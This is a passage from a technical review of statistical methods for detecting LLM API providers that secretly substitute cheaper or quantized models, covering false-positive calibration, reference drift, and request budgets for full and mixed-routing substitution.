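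Sampling error in the 120 calibration responses explains part of the excess, since it raises the expected FPR from 0.4% to about 3.4%. Even at that rate, four flags in 16 would be very unlikely. Some endpoints' behaviour probably changed between calibration and audit. The simulations behind the 1.7% figure were less likely to show such changes, because their calibration and audit responses came from the same collection. The simulations also left out 54 of the 272 possible pairs, in which the substitute was too hard to distinguish from the claimed model.

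An auditor who wants IRIS to perform as Zhang, Zhang and Qin describe should therefore collect fresh honest responses before each audit and use the exact test.

### When the reference changes

Collecting fresh responses also protects against drift, a change in the reference after the auditor has recorded its behaviour. An honest relay passes the change on to its customers. If the auditor compares the relay with old responses, the change looks like substitution.

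Fang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate by retesting their references against answers recorded in March 2026. All 16 models passed for seven weeks. In the ninth week, the audit flagged two, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and LLaMA-4-Scout. Qwen's mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and the researchers saw the same shift on the developer's own API. LLaMA-4-Scout narrowly failed, with a p-value of 4.6%, and may have been flagged by chance.

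Ten of 11 endpoints passed a single retest in September, 179 days after the start. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, above the threshold of about 9.6% at which KBF, with its original calibration, flags an endpoint claiming to be GLM-5. An auditor still using the March answers would almost certainly have accused any honest relay that passed requests to that endpoint.

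Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, the study sent each endpoint the letter "x", requested one token, and recorded the log-probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an endpoint has an 11% chance of changing within seven weeks and a 34% chance within 179 days.

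Those probabilities are rough. Chauvin and colleagues had no independent record of when providers changed their services, although Nebius, one of the hosts, told them it makes changes regularly. Providers also varied widely, from 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect much smaller changes than a substitution audit can. Many of the 37 might therefore not have led to a false accusation.

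The simplest protection is to retest the reference whenever the auditor tests a suspect. If the reference fails the test against its own recorded answers, the auditor should discard those answers. Between audits, a cheap monitor can detect changes in the reference. Hourly checks by the log-probability method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded to Chauvin and colleagues returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only text and uses prompts for which tiny changes to a model can greatly alter the output.

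After a change, the auditor should usually generate new questions instead of recalibrating the old ones. If the auditor kept GLM-5's original questions and accepted a self-disagreement rate of 16.5%, KBF's threshold would rise to a mismatch rate of about 25%. Some full substitutes might then pass, because other models can differ from a reference's recorded answers on as few as 21% of questions.

New questions can cause a different false accusation when the model has open weights. If the developer updates its own endpoint, an independent host may still serve the weights originally published. An audit based on the developer's new behaviour could flag the host, even though it has changed nothing and may be serving exactly what it advertised. A local copy of the published weights is therefore a safer reference than the developer's API.

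## Measuring the detection of full substitution

To measure the true-positive rate (TPR) for full substitution, a researcher picks a claimed model, sends every audit request to a different model, and counts how often the audit flags it. In one respect this is easier than measuring the false-positive rate (FPR), because the researcher chose the substitute and so knows that every flag is correct. The estimate assumes that the provider does not adapt, but a provider can train or prompt a substitute to resemble the claimed model.

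Fang et al. and Wang et al. audited many pairs of models once each, so their TPR is the share of pairs flagged. Gao et al. and Zhu et al. simulated between 100 and 500 audits for each pair, so their figures give the test's power against one particular substitute. The share of pairs flagged depends heavily on which pairs the researcher includes. Adding a few pairs of nearly identical models lowers it even though the test hasn't changed.

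### Which pairs count

The 16 models in KBF's evaluation form 240 pairs of a claimed model and a different served model. Fang and colleagues classed six of the models as flagship, five as mid-range and five as budget. They called a pair "economically relevant" if the served model came from the claimed model's tier or a cheaper one. KBF flagged all 155 of these pairs, including 12 in which both models came from the same family. It also flagged 72 of the 85 upgrades, where the served model came from a more expensive tier. The TPR over all 240 pairs is 94.6%.

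Leaving out upgrades makes sense if the question is whether relays cheat to save money, but the tiers only roughly indicate which substitutions would do so. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 are both in the flagship tier, so the 155 pairs include one where a relay sells Gemini but serves Opus, which costs ten times as much. About half of the 70 same-tier pairs would raise the relay's costs.

GPT-4.1-nano was the claimed model in ten of the 13 missed upgrades, Qwen3.5-9B in two and Qwen3.5-27B in one. A weaker substitute gets many of KBF's questions wrong, but a stronger one knows many of the correct answers and so agrees with the claimed model on them. Mismatches made up 72% to 79% of the answers when a relay claimed to serve a flagship model but served GPT-4.1-nano, and only 17% to 21% when it claimed to serve GPT-4.1-nano but served a flagship model.

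Even 17% is well above the 7.3% rate at which GPT-4.1-nano contradicts itself. KBF missed these substitutes partly because it had only 109 questions for that model, which raised the upper bound on an honest mismatch rate to 15.3%. If all 109 answers are usable, the audit flags a substitution only at 24 or more mismatches (22%). With 400 questions and the same rate of self-contradiction, the threshold would fall to about 14%, and KBF would probably catch most of the flagship models it missed.

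The format of the questions seems to matter much less. Fang and colleagues tried four other formats, including ordinary questions sent one at a time, on five models. With each format, they caught all ten substitutes and flagged none of the five honest endpoints.

### What 630 out of 630 shows

AgentProv gives the same result whichever of the two endpoints is the claimed model. Wang and colleagues tested it on all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models, using 20 tool-choice prompts with 50 responses each, and it flagged every pair. It also flagged all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models and all 324 pairs of an OpenAI model with an open-weight one.

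MET and RUT also flagged all 630 pairs, so this experiment cannot show which test detects substitution best. Using fewer requests makes the task hard enough to be informative. The table gives the share of pairs that AgentProv flagged with smaller and larger audits.

| Prompts | 5 responses each | 10 responses each | 25 responses each | 50 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7% | 66.7% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
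| 10 | 60.5% | 91.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 40 | 64.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |

An auditor limited to 100 requests would do much better to send ten prompts ten times each (91.9%) than 20 prompts five times each (65.6%). With five responses per prompt, the squared differences that make up AgentProv's statistic are mostly due to chance. Doubling the responses per prompt halves the chance part of each squared difference, but doubling the number of prompts only averages the same noise over more terms.

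The 630 pairs are also much weaker evidence than 630 separate experiments, because each model appears in 35 of them. One unusual model can therefore supply 35 easy detections. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for example, was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models as they were from one another. One model can also supply most of the misses, as in KBF's results, where a single model accounted for ten of the 13. The 36 models can form only 18 pairs with no model in common, and detecting all 18 would be consistent with a true TPR as low as 85%. KBF's 16 models can form eight such pairs.

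Most pairs of models in a varied pool are also fairly easy to tell apart. For seven of the eight families with several members, the average distance between a member and an outside model was 1.8 to 3 times the average distance within the family. A dishonest host of a large open-weight model may well substitute a smaller sibling or a quantized copy, so the average detection rate over all pairs probably overstates the host's risk of being caught.

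### Quantized versions, fine-tunes and siblings

Text classifiers become less accurate as the models being compared become more similar. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier work had used such classifiers to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one series with about 80%. The classifiers did no better than chance at telling models from their 8-bit versions, even when trained on 10,000 responses from each version.

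MET's first published results, from 2024, looked better. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark slightly biases the choice of words so that software can later recognize the text.)

Another set of simulated audits covered swaps among 13 models, again with 250 responses per endpoint. MET detected every swap in all of these audits, except for swaps within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B in 75% of audits, and Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B in 76%. The first of these swaps matters because a host can save money by serving the 8B model in place of the 70B one. Because the 13 models do not all split text into tokens the same way, the audits compared characters instead, which lowers MET's power.

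Later results on 8-bit weights are less encouraging. Cai and colleagues found that MET's power on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which a test would achieve by flagging 5% of endpoints at random. Wang and colleagues gave MET 1,250 responses per endpoint, and it still failed to flag 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. RUT and AgentProv also missed both. These results may differ from the 2024 results because the studies used different models or rounded weights to 8 bits in different ways. A pass from any of these tests does not reliably rule out 8-bit weights.

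Four-bit weights are easier to detect. All three tests flagged a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B, although AgentProv had missed the 4-bit Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues measured power more precisely, with 500 simulated audits per setting and 100 suspect responses per audit. They report the average power over all substitution rates from 0 to 1:

| Model | RUT, 4-bit | MET, 4-bit | RUT, 8-bit | MET, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
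| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

This average is the "statistical power AUC", the area under the curve of power against substitution rate. Because power generally rises with the substitution rate, the TPR for full substitution should be higher than the figure shown. A test that scores 0.05 does no better than flagging 5% of endpoints at random.

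Light fine-tuning is easier to detect than 8-bit rounding, as expected, since people fine-tune a model to change what it writes and quantize it hoping to change that as little as possible. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and MET had more than 50% power after a single pass through them, even when the examples were code and the audit prompts came from Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 examples with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and RUT detected the change within the first pass.

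### Smaller changes and cheaper tests

Cai and colleagues considered log-probabilities the strongest software-based evidence, though not accurate enough to settle the question. In principle, an endpoint serving the claimed model should return the same log-probabilities as a local copy, so small changes should be much easier to see and a single response could expose a substitute. In practice, they found that the values do not match. Changing the inference program or the graphics processor shifted the log-probabilities of even the first few tokens. A commercial host also processes many customers' requests in one batch, which can alter the arithmetic again. In a related check on 100 prompts, with each model always choosing its most likely token, no host's text exactly matched a local copy's.

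Chauvin and colleagues deal with the noise by averaging it. Their one-letter test repeats the request several times at each endpoint and records the log-probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token. If a candidate is missing from one response, the test gives it the lowest log-probability in that response. It then averages each candidate's log-probability at each endpoint and computes

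S = the average, over all candidates, of |reference average − suspect average|

Suppose three candidates average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 at the reference, and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.08 at the suspect. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, so S is 0.05. Values also vary between identical requests, so the test shuffles the endpoint labels, as MET does, to check whether 0.05 is larger than that variation would explain.

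To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by its AUROC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Log-probability tracking averaged 0.915, a multiple-choice algebra exam 0.878 and MET 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $146 with MET and $332 with the exam.

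The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reached an AUROC of 0.9 when about one weight in 1,000 had been deleted, whereas MET reached that level only when half the weights had been deleted. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every test. In one small Qwen model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

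Few endpoints return log-probabilities, however. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gets similar sensitivity from text alone, using prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model makes one of these tokens much more likely than the other. If two tokens have equal scores before sampling and a change raises one score by 0.05, the odds between them move from 1:1 to only 1.05:1 at temperature 1, but to about 148:1 at temperature 0.01.

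To find such prompts, the auditor sends many very short ones three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The researchers found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then sampled the reference 50 times on each of five such prompts, and the suspect three times on each. In tests on nine models, this method had an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. At the same price, MET at temperature 0 had an AUROC of 0.61, and it reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

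The researchers also ran the method on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

For now, both methods are better suited to deciding when to run a fuller substitution audit than to replacing one. They detect changes from an endpoint's own past behaviour, and the unchanged models in the laboratory tests ran on the same kind of hardware and software as the reference. An audit usually compares two different hosts, and a test that can detect one step of fine-tuning may also detect a different graphics processor. Near-ties also carry over only partly between hosts. A prompt with a near-tie at one host had 2.4 times the usual odds of having one at another host of the same model, compared with 1.07 times for different models.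 Near-ties therefore give some evidence of which model is running, but an honest host will often lack the reference's near-ties.

### Comparing tests at the same false-positive rate

A TPR means little without its FPR. In the six-deployment experiment by Fang and colleagues, MET detected every substitute but had an FPR of 97%. An audit that flagged 97% of endpoints at random would catch almost as many substitutes.

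Sometimes one test is better on both counts, as in that experiment, where IRIS caught slightly more substitutes than LLMmap with far fewer false alarms. When one test has both more detections and more false alarms, the researcher has to compare the tests at the same false-alarm rate. To do this, the researcher runs both on the same honest endpoints, sets each test's threshold so that it flags the same share of them, such as 5%, and then compares how many substitutes each one catches. The honest endpoints should cover the legitimate settings the auditor expects to meet, and both tests should be allowed a similar number of requests.

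Tests set to the same nominal level can still have different false-positive rates, which makes their power hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, and set both at 5%. After the change of graphics processor, RUT flagged 6% to 9% of audits, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged at most 0.4%. RUT also had higher average power against 4-bit Llama, 0.64 to 0.47, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was in effect using a much stricter threshold. The gap would probably be smaller at equal false-positive rates.

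AUROC avoids this problem by covering every possible threshold, so it doesn't show which threshold to use or how the test performs there. Three invented tests, each with an AUROC of 0.90, illustrate this. In test A, the scores of honest and substituted endpoints follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. In test B, a fifth of the substituted endpoints score just like honest ones, and the rest score above every honest endpoint. In test C, a fifth of the honest endpoints score just like substituted ones, perhaps because of unusual settings, and the rest score below every substituted endpoint.

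| Test | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: overlapping bell curves | 30% | 57% | 83% |
| B: some substitutes look honest | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| C: some honest endpoints look like substitutes | 5% | 25% | 100% |

Test B is the better choice for an auditor who might publicly accuse a provider, and test C is better for someone who is screening endpoints privately and can tolerate an FPR of 20%. AUROC does not distinguish the two tests. Any method that reacts strongly to system prompts or sampling settings could realistically behave like test C.

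The same caution applies to the change detectors, because an AUROC of 0.915, averaged over changes that range from trivial to destructive, does not determine how many substitutes the test would catch at a 1% FPR. To monitor commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues had to choose a threshold separately, and they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule is far stricter than a 5% test, and its detection rate cannot be calculated from the laboratory AUROC.

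## How many requests it takes to detect mixed routing

Compared with full substitution, a provider that sends only one request in ten to a substitute keeps a tenth of the savings, but an auditor may need 100 times as many requests to detect the substitute. The increase depends mainly on whether the substitute sometimes writes responses that the named model almost never would.

### What mixing does to an average

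Most audits compare averages, such as the share of answers that mismatch. Because Q − P = π(R − P), mixed routing shifts any average by π times as much as full substitution would. The chance variation in the average is about the same in both cases, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests. A shift one tenth the size therefore takes about 100 times as many requests to detect.

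Squared distances shrink even faster. Gao and colleagues define the MMD as the squared distance between the average features of two endpoints' responses. (Statisticians usually write this as MMD², as in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014).) Mixed routing multiplies the distance by π, and therefore the MMD by π². Suppose the reference, asked for a colour, answers red 75% of the time and blue 25%, and the substitute does the reverse. The MMD between them is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With π = 10%, the suspect endpoint answers red 70% of the time, and its MMD from the reference is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is 1% of the MMD under full substitution.

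Detecting the 10% mixture takes 100 times as many responses as detecting the full substitute. It would take 10,000 times as many if the noise in the MMD shrank as slowly as the noise in an ordinary average. It shrinks faster because the largest source of variation in the estimate cancels out when the two endpoints have the same distribution, a property that *B-tests* (2013) calls degeneracy. The remaining noise is inversely proportional to the number of responses. In the colour example, a 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting the full substitute with roughly 12 responses per endpoint, and the 10% mixture with roughly 1,250.

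RUT has the same problem. In the earlier example, a substitute that answered every request had an ω² of about 1.3, above the threshold of 0.46. If the substitute answers only 10% of requests, it adds 0.013 to ω², while chance alone contributes 0.17 on average.

Averaging across responses discards the differences between them. Under mixed routing, each response still comes entirely from one model, so a tenth of the responses carry as much evidence as they would under full substitution, and the rest carry none. An auditor who examines responses one at a time may be able to pick out those that came from the substitute model.

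Statisticians have studied this problem for decades under the name "sparse mixtures". *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) states it as a choice between F and (1 − ε)F + εG, which is the mixed-routing formula in different notation. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, show that the limit on detection depends on how the two distributions compare at a particular quantile of F. For an auditor, this means that detection depends on how much more often the substitute writes responses that the named model rarely writes.

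### How IRIS finds tells

IRIS, the test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, prompts the endpoint for a short random string, such as eight digits or sixteen zeros and ones. Language models are bad at this and produce some strings far more often than others. For example, gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting began 41% of its digit strings with 274, compared with the 0.1% expected from a fair generator.

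The auditor first collects labelled strings from the named model and from several candidate substitutes. Software converts each string into up to 179 numbers that describe, for example, how often each symbol appears, how long the runs are and which symbols follow which. A classifier trained on these numbers estimates the probability that the named model produced a given string. The string's score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a score of 0.7 and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. A string counts as a tell if its score is above a preset cutoff.

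Let a be the honest tell rate, the share of the named model's own responses that are tells, and let q be the same share for the substitute. The suspect endpoint's tell rate is then

p = (1 − π)a + πq = a + π(q − a)

The auditor wants a to be low and q to be high. A higher cutoff lowers both.

Asking for longer strings does not reliably reduce the number of requests needed. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked three sizes of Qwen3 for strings of different lengths, the accuracy of identifying the model from one response rose from 94% at 16 symbols to 100% at 32, then fell to 83% at 128. Under mixed routing, an audit also can't detect the substitute at any string length if the substitute answers none of the requests. With π = 10% and fewer than 29 requests, the chance of this is above 5%.

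### When one tell is enough

Suppose tells almost never come from the named model. The auditor can then flag the endpoint as soon as one appears. Each request produces a tell with probability at least πq, so the chance of seeing none in m requests is at most (1 − πq)^m, which is below e^(−πqm). To keep the chance of a miss below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (πq)

For π = 10%, q = 50% and 95% power, this is 3.00 / 0.05, or 60 requests. Halving π doubles the number.

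Calibration is again the difficulty. The false-positive rate over m requests is at most ma, where a is the honest tell rate, so keeping it below 5% over 60 requests requires an honest tell rate below 0.083%. By the 3/n rule, showing that takes about 3,600 reference responses with no tells. If one tell appears, it takes about 5,700.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin fell short of this when they set cutoffs using 1,000 reference responses. They measured a false-positive rate for whole audits of between 9% and 14% with strings of sixteen zeros and ones, but at most 4% with eight-digit strings. The problem therefore depends on how often the named model itself produces unusual strings.

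Waiting for a second tell greatly reduces the calibration needed. The table gives the requirements for π = 10%, q = 50%, 95% power and a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Only the substitute's tells count towards detection.

| Flag at | Requests to the suspect | Honest tell rate must be below | Reference responses needed, if none is a tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tell | 60 | 0.08% | 3,600 |
| 2 tells | 95 | 0.37% | 800 |
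| 3 tells | 126 | 0.65% | 460 |
| 6 tells | 210 | 1.2% | 240 |

Waiting for two tells adds 35 requests to the audit but reduces the number of reference responses by 2,800, from 3,600 to 800. It also makes calibration more likely to succeed. If the named model produces a tell once in 5,000 responses, the chance of seeing none is 49% in 3,600 responses and 85% in 800. *API-TAIL* makes a similar trade, tolerating between 5 and 8 outliers in 200 responses to allow for honest differences in settings.

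### When the named model produces tells too

For some pairs of models, no cutoff makes honest tells rare while leaving the substitute's tells common. The auditor then has to accept an honest tell rate of, say, 5% and test whether the suspect's rate is higher. With z = 1.645 for both the 5% false-positive rate and the 5% chance of a miss, the number of requests is approximately

m = z² × [√(a(1 − a)) + √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − a)²

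With a = 5%, q = 50% and π = 10%, the suspect's tell rate is 9.5% and m is about 350. With π = 5%, the rate is 7.25% and m is about 1,200.

| Substitution rate | Flag on any tell (a close to zero) | Count tells (a = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 110 |
| 10% | 60 | 350 |
| 5% | 120 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 600 | 26,500 |

The middle column scales as 1/π. The last column approaches 1/π² scaling because the formula divides by the square of the gap p − a, which is proportional to π. Halving π from 10% to 5% multiplies the requests in the last column by 3.5 rather than 4, because the suspect's tell rate also varies a little less when it is lower.

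The figure of 350 applies when the auditor knows the honest tell rate exactly. If the auditor instead measures it with an equal number of fresh reference responses, the audit takes about 720 requests to each endpoint, or 1,440 in all, which is still fewer than the 3,660 for the any-tell rule with its calibration. The any-tell rule takes fewer requests overall when π is a few percent or less, or when the auditor can reuse one calibration for many endpoints before the reference changes.

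An auditor can easily apply the wrong formula. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that 72 requests are enough to detect a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B that answers 10% of requests. They used the formula for the any-tell rule, but they measured their q of 42% at a cutoff where about 5% of honest responses are also tells. At that cutoff, the any-tell rule would flag an honest endpoint 97.5% of the time over 72 requests. Counting tells would control the false-positive rate but take about 490 requests.

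### What decides between the two laws

The 1/π law requires a cutoff at which the substitute still produces tells often while the honest tell rate is far below π. Whether one exists depends on how quickly q falls as the auditor raises the cutoff. Zhang, Zhang and Qin describe this with a tail exponent κ, assuming that q is roughly proportional to a^κ when a is small. If the auditor flags on any tell and lowers a as the audit gets longer, so that ma stays at 5%, the number of requests is proportional to

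(1/π)^(1/(1 − κ))

If κ = 0, the substitute's tell rate does not fall, and the number of requests needed to detect mixed routing grows as 1/π. If κ = ½, the number grows as 1/π². As κ approaches 1, it becomes impractically large.

Suppose that q is 50% when a is 5%, and that κ = ½. Making honest tells 100 times rarer then makes the substitute's tells 10 times rarer. With π = 10%, the any-tell rule would need about 3,590 requests. The auditor would do far better to keep the 5% cutoff and count tells, which would take 350 requests.

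Sometimes no test can escape the 1/π² law. Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that any test with a false-positive rate of α and a miss rate of δ needs at least

(1 − α − δ)² / (π² × χ²)

requests. Here χ² is a measure of the difference between the models: the sum of (R − P)² / P over all possible responses. Suppose the auditor asks for a coin flip, and the named model answers heads 50% of the time and the substitute 60%. Then χ² is 0.04. With π = 10%, every test needs at least 2,025 requests, and simply counting heads needs about 27,000. If the substitute often writes responses that the named model almost never does, χ² is enormous and the limit has no practical effect until π is tiny.

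### Evidence for the 1/π law

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested the law on 17 models available through OpenRouter by mixing real responses in known proportions. They measured how many requests it took for a mixed endpoint to get a higher average score than an honest one 95% of the time. The median over pairs was about 8 requests at π = 40%, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%, doubling each time π halved.

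This compares rankings, so it does not show that the law holds at a fixed false-positive rate. A smaller experiment did show this, using Qwen3-8B as the named model, two smaller Qwen3 models as substitutes and about 3,000 responses from each. The number of requests needed grew as 1/π raised to a power between 1.0 and 1.12.

The tail exponents mostly agree. For eight-digit strings, the median κ was 0.02 among the 17 models and 0.09 in a larger set of 45. In the larger set, κ was consistent with zero for 62% of the pairs that IRIS could separate well enough to measure, but 9% had a κ of at least 0.4. Even the near-zero values probably hold only over the range tested. At ordinary temperatures, every model has some chance of writing any string, so a high enough cutoff will make the strings that reveal the substitute rare too. Zhang, Zhang and Qin therefore present 1/π as a measured regularity,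 not a law that holds for arbitrarily small π.

Detection was also harder for the newest models. Among six frontier models, the number of requests needed grew roughly as (1/π)^1.4, so halving π multiplied it by about 2.6. For several pairs, substitution at rates of 5% to 10% remained undetectable even with 256 requests.

KBF compares total mismatches instead of looking for rare responses, so it should follow the 1/π² law. Under that law, doubling the requests lowers the smallest detectable π by a factor of about 1.4. Fang and colleagues tested four substitutes from the named model's own class, and for each, a second round of questions lowered the smallest π detected with 95% power by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.6.

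### The pairs that stay hidden

In their main simulations, Zhang, Zhang and Qin required q to exceed a by at least 15 percentage points, which excluded 54 of the 272 pairs. For a pair that just meets this requirement, with a = 5% and q = 20%, auditing by counting tells takes about 2,600 requests when π = 10%.

A dishonest provider might choose many of the excluded pairs, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, or two sizes of Qwen3. In other pairs, the named model's strings are so undistinctive that another model's strings rarely stand out. Five named models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for 48 of the 54 excluded pairs. Substitution can also be hard to detect from answer accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' test, one related substitute went undetected in every simulation at π = 10%.

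Under full substitution, IRIS needs only about eight requests to tell the same models apart, because every response comes from the substitute and small differences add up in the average score. When only one in ten responses comes from the substitute, the other nine dilute those differences, and the 1/π² law suggests that the audit would need hundreds of requests.

The tell rate also depends on what the auditor knows about possible substitutes. Zhang, Zhang and Qin built a version of the detector using only the named model's responses. With this version, the typical q for eight-digit strings fell from 98% to 13%, which multiplies the any-tell budget by about seven. At π = 10%, the budget rises from 31 requests to about 230.

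### Fixing the budget in advance

An auditor who keeps sending requests until something looks suspicious will eventually flag an honest endpoint. IRIS avoids this by setting the number of requests before the audit starts. For mixed routing, the auditor does the following:

1. Choose the smallest substitution rate worth detecting, the false-positive rate α and the acceptable chance of a miss δ.
2. Run a pilot on labelled responses, measuring a and q at several cutoffs, such as those that 2%, 5%, 10% and 15% of honest responses exceed.
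3. For each cutoff and each possible m, find the smallest number of tells that an honest endpoint would reach with probability at most α, and calculate the chance that the mixed endpoint reaches it.
4. Choose the cutoff that reaches a power of 1 − δ with the fewest requests, and fix the cutoff, the number of requests and the number of tells that triggers a flag.

Adding a request can reduce the power, because tells come in whole numbers. With a = 5%, p = 10% and a 5% test, an audit of seven requests flags at two tells and has 15% power. An audit of eight needs three tells and has 4% power. IRIS therefore looks for a budget beyond which the power never again drops below the target. In the example that needed 350 requests, this raises the budget to about 390.

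With a fixed budget, the customer knows what the audit will cost and may find that it is not worth running. The alternative is a test designed to be checked after every response. Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried one that keeps a running score, as Artola Velasco and colleagues' audit of token billing does. At π = 30%, it stopped after an average of 28 requests for one substitute and 68 for another, and it flagged fewer than 1% of honest streams within 200 requests. Such a test is attractive when requests are expensive, but the auditor cannot know the final cost beforehand.

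For full substitution, the pilot instead measures how quickly errors fall over the first four requests and extrapolates. If the error is 20% with one request, 10% with two and 5% with three, it should drop below 1% with six. These forecasts worked fairly well. On one hard type of prompt, giving every pair of models the same number of requests, about nine, met the accuracy target for 73% of pairs. Using the pilot to give difficult pairs more requests met the target for 87%, with the same average number of requests per pair.

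### Why the promised power rarely arrived

The budgets for mixed routing were much less reliable. Zhang, Zhang and Qin set π = 30%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 90%. The method found a workable budget for 258 of the 272 pairs, averaging 112 requests. They then simulated audits with responses that the pilot had not used. Only 17.8% of the 258 pairs reached 90% power, and the average power was 73%, so the audits missed 27% of substitutions instead of the planned 10%.

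They attribute the shortfall to the small calibration samples of about 33 responses. If the substitute's true tell rate is 40%, there is about a one in five chance that at least 16 of 33 responses will be tells, making the rate look close to 50%. With π = 30% and an honest tell rate of 5%, an auditor relying on that estimate would budget about 40 requests and expect nearly 90% power, but the real power would be 76%.

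Small samples are probably not the whole explanation. The method allowed for sampling error by using a cautious upper bound for a and a cautious lower bound for q. For any one cutoff, both bounds should hold at least 80% of the time. But choosing whichever of four cutoffs needs the fewest requests favours those that did well by chance, which lowers power and raises the false-positive rate. The classifier's scores also cluster, so a cutoff near a cluster can give quite different tell rates in the pilot and in the audit.

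An auditor can reduce all three problems with a larger pilot. With 400 responses instead of 33, the standard error of a tell rate near 50% falls from 9 percentage points to 2.5. Choosing the cutoff on one set of responses and measuring the tell rates on another would also help. Until an auditor has checked the power in this way, a planned miss rate of 10% is unconfirmed, and a verdict of SAME deserves less weight.

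The budgets also assume that the provider chooses a model independently for each request. A provider might instead assign each session to one model. If it sends 10% of sessions to the substitute, an auditor who makes all 60 requests in one session has at most about a 10% chance of catching it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated milder clustering with 80 requests at π = 30%. Power fell from essentially 100% with independent routing to 77% when the provider switched models in blocks averaging 16 requests. Clustering doesn't affect the false-positive rate, because an honest endpoint never substitutes responses. Auditors can address the loss of power by spreading their requests over many sessions, accounts and times of day.

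## What experiments on mixed routing found

Outsiders rarely know what share of a provider's requests goes to a substitute, so researchers measure detection on mixtures they build themselves. They collect responses from two known models and assemble each audit by drawing every response from the substitute with probability π and from the named model otherwise.

The table uses π for the substituted share. Wang and colleagues report the genuine share, so their 0.4 becomes π = 60%. Cai and colleagues switch to the substituted share in their experiment.

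| Test | Named model and substitute | Requests | π | Power | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 218 pairs of commercial models | 80 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 30%, 67%, 85% | 1.7% on average |
| API-TAIL | Main substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it | 200 | 10% | 33% to 100% | up to 6.9% |
| API-TAIL | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer, long responses | 200 | 10% | 0% | up to 0.2% |
| MET and RUT, with API-TAIL's list of honest settings | Main substitutes, short responses | 200 | 10% | 0% | up to 0.5% |
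| RUT, as Zhu and colleagues ran it | 4-bit versions of three models | 100 | average over 0% to 100% | 39% to 64% | 5% nominal |
| MET, as Cai and colleagues ran it | 8-bit version of a 70B Llama model | 25 prompts | 20% | about 5% | 5% nominal |
| AgentProv | GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o | 1,000 in the standard audit | 60% and above | flagged; not at 50% | 5% nominal |
| AgentProv | GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-5.4 | 1,000 in the standard audit | 70% and above | flagged; not at 60% | 5% nominal |
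| KBF, two rounds | Four budget substitutes | roughly 25 to 70 per round | 15% to 34% | 95% | 5% nominal |
| KBF, two rounds | Four substitutes of the same class | roughly 25 to 70 per round | 22% to 55% | 95% | 5% nominal |

The results in the table are not directly comparable across tests, because the studies chose very different substitutes and their requests return different amounts of text. An IRIS request returns one short random string, a KBF request up to ten factual answers, and an API-TAIL request up to 30 or 400 tokens of ordinary text. Still, at π = 10% only API-TAIL had high power, and only against some substitutes.

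### Which substitutes escape

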